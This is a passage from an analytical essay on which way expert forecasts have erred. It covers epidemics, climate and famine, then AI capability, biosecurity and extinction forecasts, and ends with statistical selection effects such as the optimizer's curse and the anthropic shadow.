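Some experts may not have expected the second wave that arrived that autumn. That can't be the whole explanation, because Britain had already passed 40,000 deaths by the end of the summer. But this is only one epidemic, however many experts forecast it.

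An epidemic forecast from 2014 erred by much more in the other direction. That September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases including unreported ones. By that date the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000.

The agency's forecast assumed no further efforts to control the disease. In the same model, the epidemic would fade if about 70% of patients received care in places where they couldn't infect others. Governments and aid agencies then sent help, and people in the affected countries changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Cases in Liberia began to fall before American troops had finished most of the treatment centres they were building, so the local changes probably mattered a great deal. The forecast was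 much too high as a prediction of what actually happened, but we can't observe what would have happened without these efforts.

In an epidemic, a small error in the forecast growth rate becomes a large error in the number of cases. Cases that double every 20 days increase 64-fold in 120 days, but cases that double every 40 days increase only eightfold. A forecaster who misjudges how much people will change their behaviour can easily be too high or too low by a factor of eight after four months.

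### Climate

People have accused climate scientists both of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists play it down. In their view, scientists value restraint and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm, so they tend to choose the less alarming of the estimates that the evidence allows.

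One of their main examples was sea level. Satellites showed it rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had published a central projection of less than 2 millimetres a year. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the range left out any future speeding up of the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists didn't understand it well enough to estimate it. The panel said so openly, but many readers saw only the range. Leaving out the faster ice flow was the same error as leaving a failure mode out of a reactor study. In 2021 the panel projected a rise of up to about one metre by 2100 with very high emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise of almost two metres.

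Another example of scientists underestimating change, the loss of Arctic sea ice, has become weaker with time. When Brysse and colleagues wrote, the ice had been shrinking faster than most models predicted. But in 2025 England and colleagues reported that the area remaining each September had hardly fallen in the previous 20 years, probably because natural variation had temporarily offset some of the effect of warming. Sea ice had looked like a clear case partly because of when people compared it with the models.

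Temperature forecasts have been mostly accurate. Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007, and ten matched the warming that followed. Some of the others were wrong about future emissions rather than about how the atmosphere would respond to them. After the researchers corrected for the difference between assumed and actual influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 matched.

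Some newer climate models predict too much warming. In 2022 Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues warned in *Nature* about a group of models in which doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by more than 5°C. The IPCC had concluded from several kinds of evidence that the figure was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, and many of the hottest models also reproduced past temperatures poorly. Averaging all the models would overstate future warming. The IPCC had already given these models less weight in its own temperature projections, but researchers studying the effects of warming on crops or rivers often kept using the plain average.

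The record heat of the following years made the cool end of the range harder to believe. It did not prove the hottest models right, because temperatures over a few years depend partly on natural variation and on air pollution, which cools the planet. Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that human activity had warmed the planet at about 0.27°C per decade over the previous ten years, faster than before. In the same year, Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity to carbon dioxide failed to match satellite measurements of how quickly the Earth's rate of heat gain was increasing.

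Scientists can therefore underestimate change in one part of a subject and overestimate it in another. The IPCC's sea-level range was too low because it left out a process that could only add to the rise. The hot models include the relevant processes but seem to represent some of them, especially clouds, in a way that amplifies warming too much. Someone who had learned only that climate forecasts are too cautious would have adjusted the hot models' projections upwards, making them less accurate.

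### Famine and political upheaval

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and most of the deaths were in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia.

Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing quickly, but he underestimated how much more food farmers could grow with new varieties of wheat and rice, fertiliser and irrigation. India, which he thought was beyond help, more than doubled its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. He had listed the problems more fully than the solutions, as we would expect of a critic. The new varieties already existed when he wrote, so this solution was foreseeable.

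A large set of forecasts is a better test of whether predictions of collapse are usually wrong than one famous failure. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Experts often had to estimate how likely something, such as a country's political freedom or growth rate, was to stay about the same, rise or fall. They gave too much probability to change, and most would have done better by relying on base rates.

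Tetlock's experts overpredicted changes for the better as well as for the worse. Some expected booms and peaceful reforms that never happened. But if a disaster would be a break with the present, as a coup or a civil war usually is, his results are a reason to suspect that specialists in the subject will overestimate its probability.

The political experts were also too confident at both ends of the scale. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain did not happen. An expert who gives a coup a 40% chance may therefore be overestimating the risk, but one who says it can't happen is underestimating it.

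The economists expected too little change and Tetlock's experts expected too much, partly because they made different kinds of forecast. The economists gave a single growth figure, which tends to stay near the middle. Tetlock's experts divided probability among several outcomes, two of which usually involved change, so a tendency to spread probability evenly would raise the total they gave to change.

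### The direction depends on what was missing

| Forecast | Direction of error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers on the shuttle | Risk far too low | They ignored the record of earlier rockets |
| NASA's analysis of Apollo | Risk too high | It underestimated what care and testing could achieve |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Risk probably too low | It left out operator errors and poor instruments |
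| Economists on recessions | Slumps too small | They stayed too close to ordinary growth |
| Experts on COVID-19 deaths | Too low | Their ranges were too narrow, and some may have expected only one wave |
| Ebola projection, 2014 | Too high | It assumed that people would not respond |
| IPCC on sea level, 2007 | Too low | It left out faster ice flow |
| Hottest climate models | Too high | They probably amplify warming too much |
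| Ehrlich on famine | Far too high | He underestimated new crops and farming methods |
| Tetlock's experts | Change too likely | They gave too little weight to base rates |

We can't find a general direction by counting the rows, because people remember and study these forecasts for different reasons, and a different choice of cases would give a different count. The reasons for the errors are more useful. Several of the forecasts that were too low left out ways for things to go wrong, while the famine and Ebola forecasts left out ways people would respond.

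This gives us good grounds to raise a very low calculated risk for a complicated machine, especially a new one, if the calculation covers only a list of failures. The shuttle and the reactors suggest multiplying the risk by between two and ten, and NASA staff have proposed adding a margin of this kind. Anyone given a figure like the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 should discard it rather than adjust it, because nobody calculated it from evidence.

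The same evidence gives no reason to raise a forecast that is already high because it extends a dangerous trend. If such a forecast assumes that nobody will respond, it should probably come down, but only when people can see the danger coming and have time to respond. Farmers had years to plant better wheat, and Liberians could see their neighbours dying of Ebola, but the crew of Challenger had 73 seconds and no way to escape.

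## Which way have forecasts about AI been wrong?

People have been forecasting the progress of modern AI for only a few years, so their record is much shorter than that of reactor engineers or economists. The record also depends on the kind of forecast. Some forecasts are about capabilities, such as an AI's score on a mathematics test. Others are about effects in the world, such as how much AI companies will earn, or whether a beginner can do a virologist's laboratory work with an AI's help. People care most about forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can check by counting outcomes.

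So far, forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more often than they have overestimated them, and they have erred in both directions about its effects. People who worry about AI sometimes infer from the underestimates of capability that forecasters also underestimate the danger, but that conclusion needs several more premises.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in a particular danger such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

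By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
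| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results came largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If one breakthrough was bound to produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. The experts did better in both cases, since the chance by their figures is about 65 times higher in the first and about 4 times higher in the second.

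The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Trusting whoever expected the most progress, based on the AI results, would have made the climate forecasts worse.

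Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individually, they did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. The institute explains that such rules suited many of the questions, which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal.

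### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead. The AI Digest, a newsletter, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If people alarmed about AI tend to overestimate its progress, this group should have done so.

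| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

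The forecasts of test scores were good on the whole, with one too high and two too low. The forecast of revenue was only about half the real figure, partly because the organisers had given people an out-of-date starting point. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast the test scores about as well as those who expected them later, so we can't tell from these questions which group is right about the longer term.

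AI improved even faster in 2026. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. This rise alone doesn't show that forecasters were wrong, because some may have predicted it. To find out, we need to compare it with forecasts recorded in advance.

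The best current source of forecasts about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month or so. The panel includes experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI and science in August and September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the unsolved problems by 2040.

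In November 2026, a little over a year after the forecast, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. The outcome is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance had been the same each year, the forecast would have implied only about a 7% chance by November 2026, and even less if the experts expected AI's chances to grow over time.

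In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey began on 20 April, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

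Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. In the same survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates could be far too late, but the recent forecasting errors don't show that they are, because they concern tests and mathematical proofs rather than whole occupations.

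Readers of such surveys also have to check what people were forecasting. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of that progress. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and everyone else something slower, and so see almost no chance that the panel as a whole would call progress rapid. Readers spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the results.

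### The dates in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who publish their revisions, may be the clearest case of forecasters first expecting too much and then too little. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year but that their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought events would more likely than not move more slowly than in the story.

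During 2025, events moved more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantities they had forecast was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they raised to about 75% with more data. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median forecast of late 2029 for AI that could replace a company's human programmers. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that human-level AI was not coming in 2027 and complained that American policy had relied on a fantasy.

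Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing the programmers was mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

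If METR is right, the group overcorrected when it pushed its dates back. But METR also said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If it was 1.3 times as fast, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, and there would be much less to explain. Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect powerful AI sooner, but he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

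AI 2027 was less accurate about politics than about technology. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said its biggest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, though it thought a different measure might have shown more of an increase. The scenario also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern too, which suggests that people who follow AI closely expect others to notice it sooner than those others do.

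The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like these overestimate what AI can do in real jobs, because they extrapolate from tests with tidy tasks and clear right answers. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, of the research tasks its agents were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help. In May, Mythos had already achieved a success rate of 80% on METR's software tasks of about three hours. The tasks and models were different, so the two figures don't measure the gap exactly, but Naam has a strong case that test scores overstate performance at work. However, OpenAI's figure had doubled since March, so it doesn't support a forecast of slow progress.

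Some older predictions about AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla only began a small service in Austin in 2025. People remember such predictions because they failed, so these examples don't show how often optimists about AI are wrong. Anthropic's more recent prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

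### Passing a virology test and working in a laboratory

Biology offers the best comparison between a capability and its effect, because researchers have recorded forecasts of both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

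Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would gain a capability they considered dangerous. Taken at face value, their answers implied that they should now put the yearly risk at 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

Later in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. It asked about a slightly broader kind of disaster, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that either kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. AI had already passed the virology test, but the median answer was again 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. The predicted fivefold increase didn't appear when AI gained the capability, and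 we can't tell why from the medians. The second panel may have contained less worried people, the first panel may have overreacted to a hypothetical result, or people may stop taking a test seriously once AI has passed it.

The second panel also forecast the result of an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

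| Group | Median forecast of those completing all three core tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Virologists made the largest error, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, compared with 16% for superforecasters. These experts overestimated how much AI would help in a real laboratory, while experts in much the same fields had underestimated how well it would do on a written virology test.

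The trial shows that the forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed. If the AI group's true success rate had been the predicted 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The trial is much weaker evidence about how much AI helped, because few people succeeded in either group. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, a range that includes the increase the forecasters expected.

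There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further on most tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range around that estimate included no effect. The models often gave people wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

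The trial tested models from mid-2025. Today's are far more capable, so the trial is not a reliable estimate of how much AI would help a novice now, but it is still a fair test of the forecasts, which were about those same models. The AI Digest's respondents made the opposite error. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. However, a company can raise a rating as a precaution, while Hong and colleagues counted what people managed to do.

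### Estimates of extinction

In the Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki's entry on the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would make the groups' forecasts converge, but Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that this didn't happen, though they had months to argue and money at stake.

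The AI experts gave higher probabilities both to the progress that took place and to extinction. This is only weak evidence that their extinction estimate is the better one, because it compares two groups on one run of related events, and the groups may differ for other reasons, such as who chooses to become an AI risk expert. A better test compares individuals. When the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions, the accurate ones gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term danger than the inaccurate ones, and the correlations were all close to zero.

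That result is weaker than it seems, because most of the short-run questions had nothing to do with how dangerous a powerful AI would be, and luck plays a large part in a ranking based on 38 questions. The tournament could easily have missed a small relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about AI. Still, the record doesn't support the claim that better forecasters are more worried, or that they are less worried.

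### From faster progress to greater danger

Suppose AI can cause a catastrophe only if it becomes very powerful. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI).

The forecasting record suggests that many people underestimated the chance that powerful AI would arrive, at least for dates in the near future. It provides little evidence about the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI does arrive, which people may have overestimated. Suppose a forecaster gave powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving and catastrophe a 25% chance if it did, for an overall estimate of 5%. If the right figures were 80% and 5%, the overall chance would be 4%, so the forecaster would have overestimated the danger despite underestimating the chance of powerful AI by a factor of four.

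The first factor can't explain much of the gap between the tournament's groups either. The superforecasters on LEAP give artificial general intelligence an 80% chance this century. If the tournament's superforecasters had given it the same chance, becoming certain of it would have raised their estimate of extinction only from 0.38% to about 0.48%. For certainty to raise their estimate to the experts' 3%, they would need to have given artificial general intelligence only about a one-in-eight chance.

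When powerful AI arrives may matter more than whether it arrives at all, because an early arrival leaves people less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that LEAP's experts made in May and June 2026. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 10%.

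If we treat fast and slow progress as the only two possibilities, we can use these answers to calculate how much a mistake about the speed of progress would matter. Someone who gives fast progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 80% brings the risk to 8.4%, a little more than double. That is a serious increase, but it depends entirely on the experts' belief that fast progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress, which no past event has tested.

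Parry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked their panel to imagine that someone repeated the novice trial with newer models.

| What the forecasters assumed or knew | Median chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 |
|---|---|
| First survey, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| 25% of novices succeed with AI, and 5% without it | 0.7% |
| 50% of novices succeed with AI | 1.3% |
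| Second survey, after the real results | 0.2% |

A fivefold increase in what novices can do roughly doubled the estimated danger. It makes sense that the estimate rose less than novices' abilities, because most people who could make a virus would never want to release one, and those who did would still have to obtain materials and avoid getting caught.

So to argue that forecasters have underestimated catastrophe because they underestimated AI's capabilities, one must show that those capabilities are the dangerous ones. The novice trial suggests that an AI that can prove a theorem may be no better at helping a beginner with hands-on work. One must also show that people can't defend themselves quickly enough. The experts in the earlier biology study put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered it to 0.4% if AI companies also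 made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Governments do sometimes respond. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. But it acted only after Anthropic had released them, and forecasters have overestimated public concern, which is a reason not to count on a fast response. Faster progress could also bring better tools for defence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel associated rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from disease and ten more years of life expectancy.

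An argument of this kind must also assume that AI doesn't become easier to control as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky's rocket argument would support that assumption if aligning AI fails by default, but he and his critics disagree about whether it does, and benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement.

The surprises of the past few years should most affect people who were calm mainly because they thought AI would not become very capable soon. Suppose one of them gave powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, for an overall risk of 0.5%. If they now give it an 80% chance of arriving by then, they should raise their estimate of the risk to 8%, unless they have found another reason to think it would be safe.

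## How does selection distort the estimates and the track record?

AI experts give a higher chance of extinction than superforecasters do. They may have learned something that superforecasters haven't, or they may have become AI experts because they were already worried. In the second case, their agreement reflects who enters the field more than how great the danger is.

Selection can distort a forecast even when everyone involved is honest and careful. It can affect which estimates people report and which arguments and experts a subject attracts. It may also affect the historical record, because nobody can look back on a disaster that left no survivors.

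### Picking the highest of ten estimates

Suppose ten hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster this century. An agency that doesn't know these chances estimates each one separately. Its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The agency then warns the public about the hazard with the highest estimate.

That estimate will almost certainly be too high, because the chance that none of the ten is too high is only 1 in 1,024. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so picking the highest estimate will by itself typically lead the agency to announce a risk of about 13.1%.

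James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their example was a company that picks the investment that looks best and is then disappointed by the result. The average error is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten, and it keeps growing slowly as options are added.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, proves without assuming a bell curve that if estimates are right on average, the highest one is on average at least as high as the true risk of the hazard it describes. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the hazard that is really the most dangerous. On average, the estimate for that hazard equals its true risk, which is at least as high as any other hazard's.

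Picking the worst hazard from a list tends to overstate its risk, but the bias goes the other way when someone is looking for the safest option. Suppose a power company compares ten reactor designs, all with a true risk of one meltdown in 100,000 years, and each calculation is typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest calculated risk will typically be about one in 540,000 years, less than a fifth of the true risk.

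### Shrinking the estimates

We can remove the bias by moving each estimate towards the average before comparing them. If m is the average true risk and V is an estimate, then

corrected estimate = m + w × (V − m),

where

w = (spread of true risks)² / [(spread of true risks)² + (spread of errors)²].

Spread here means standard deviation. The agency's ten hazards all had the same true risk, so w is zero and every estimate should move all the way to 10%. If the true risks instead varied around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the errors, w would be one half. The highest of ten estimates would then average 14.4%, and moving it halfway back to 10% would give 12.2%, the average true risk of hazards picked this way.

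Shrinking can also change how hazards rank. Suppose a well-studied hazard has an estimate of 13% with a typical error of 1 point, and a speculative one has an estimate of 18% with a typical error of 4 points. If true risks vary as before, the corrected figures are 12.4% for the well-studied hazard and 11.6% for the speculative one. The speculative hazard had looked worse mainly because its estimate was less precise.

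Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) asked where the average and the spreads should come from. For ten similar dams, we can estimate them from the data. If the ten estimates differ by no more than their errors would explain, the true risks are probably much the same. We have no comparable set of cases for a risk like AI, so the average is a guess, like the fallback probability in the formula for doubtful arguments.

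The curse shrinks when the true risks are far apart, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the most dangerous hazard. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. All except the percentages are in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the right option | Average overestimate |
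|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Their original paper put the overestimate at only 0.22 for a gap of one, because of a simulation mistake that a reader helped them find.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all ten estimates use the same wrong rainfall figure, they rise or fall together, so that error adds no bias when the agency picks the highest, although it remains in every estimate. The agency could also estimate the top hazard again using new data. The new errors didn't influence the choice, so the second estimate should be right on average.

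Journals create a similar bias when they publish only statistically significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains that this exaggerates effects, especially in studies too small to detect them reliably. For example, if a pollutant's true effect is the same size as a study's typical random error, and a journal publishes only estimates at least 1.96 times that size, the published estimates will average about 2.5 times the true effect. If the true effect is four times the typical error, they will average only about 1% too high.

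### Arguments that people go looking for

Some ideas also spread more than others for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper its author co-wrote on much the same subject as Smith and Winkler's. That paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", came out a year after theirs, and other researchers cited it only three times in 20 years. The post attributes this partly to the dull title, but also says that Smith and Winkler's paper was better.

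One forecaster, who put the chance of doom from AI at about 10%, distrusts much higher estimates because of how people find and spread arguments. A small group of able people has spent years developing the case that AI will be catastrophic. No group has put the same effort into the case against, because people who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer who objects therefore meets people with a prepared answer, much like a casual doubter arguing with a professional defender of a religion.

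An invented example shows how much this could matter. A reader starts with a 10% probability of doom and hears eight arguments for it, each of which seems to double the odds. Taken at face value, they raise the probability to 97%. But suppose a dedicated group had a 90% chance of finding eight arguments this good if the danger is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Their existence should then multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 14%.

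The reader can do better by checking the arguments directly. A mathematical proof is just as sound if its author spent years looking for it. Selection is a bigger problem when arguments rely on vague concepts or analogies, because a clever person can find plausible arguments of that kind for many false conclusions.

An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where many of the arguments for doom began, disputed how one-sided the search had been. The employee argued that far more people outside this small community look for reasons to dismiss the danger, though they put less work into it. The employee added that after decades of debate, an extra year of searching on one side should matter less than it did at the start, and had also published a list of reasons to be less worried. The forecaster's side answered that the institute pays people to communicate its views, and that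 sceptics have no equivalent full-time paid staff.

The employee also warned against making the suspicion impossible to answer by assuming that pessimists who offer few reasons for hope must be hiding some, and that those who offer many can't really be pessimistic. That is a fair warning about accusing individuals of dishonesty, but the selection effect can occur even if everyone reports their reasons honestly.

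### People who become experts

Suppose 1,000 students hear about the dangers of AI, and 100 of them become very worried. If 30% of the very worried students and 1% of the others go on to work on AI safety, the field gains 30 people who are very worried and nine who are not. Of these experts, 77% are very worried, compared with 10% of the original students, even though nobody changed their mind after entering the field.

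Selection can also make experts look too calm. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to work for companies that build it, and those companies have a commercial reason to promote staff who think the work is safe. Organisations can also stop producing alarming estimates, as NASA did during Apollo, and climate scientists may prefer the less dramatic of two defensible figures. Selection therefore raises or lowers a group's average estimate depending on whether the group attracts or repels worried people. This effect disappears if people join for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they think the subject is.

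To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they studied the subject and again several years later, and include those who lost interest and left. The Persuasion Tournament is a partial substitute, because its superforecasters weren't chosen for an interest in AI. If arguments had made the experts worried, months of debate should have moved the superforecasters towards the experts' estimates, but the two groups didn't converge.

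This is some evidence for selection, but it has two weaknesses. A few months of debate may teach people less than years of research. Superforecasters are also a selected group, since they qualified by doing well on short-term questions. Forecasts of little change often score well on such questions, so the selection may have favoured people who distrust predictions of upheaval.

Some estimates already allow for this problem. One careers adviser started with the higher estimates of AI risk from people who knew more about AI, then lowered them to around 5% because of worries like these. Lowering that figure again for the same reason would count the adjustment twice.

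### The anthropic shadow

A record of past disasters may be misleading if some disasters would have left nobody to record them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, points out that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but we can't find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have killed us.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the example of a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of an eruption in a million years is 50%, and humans survive 10% of eruptions. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption, and humans survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. People who took that frequency as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

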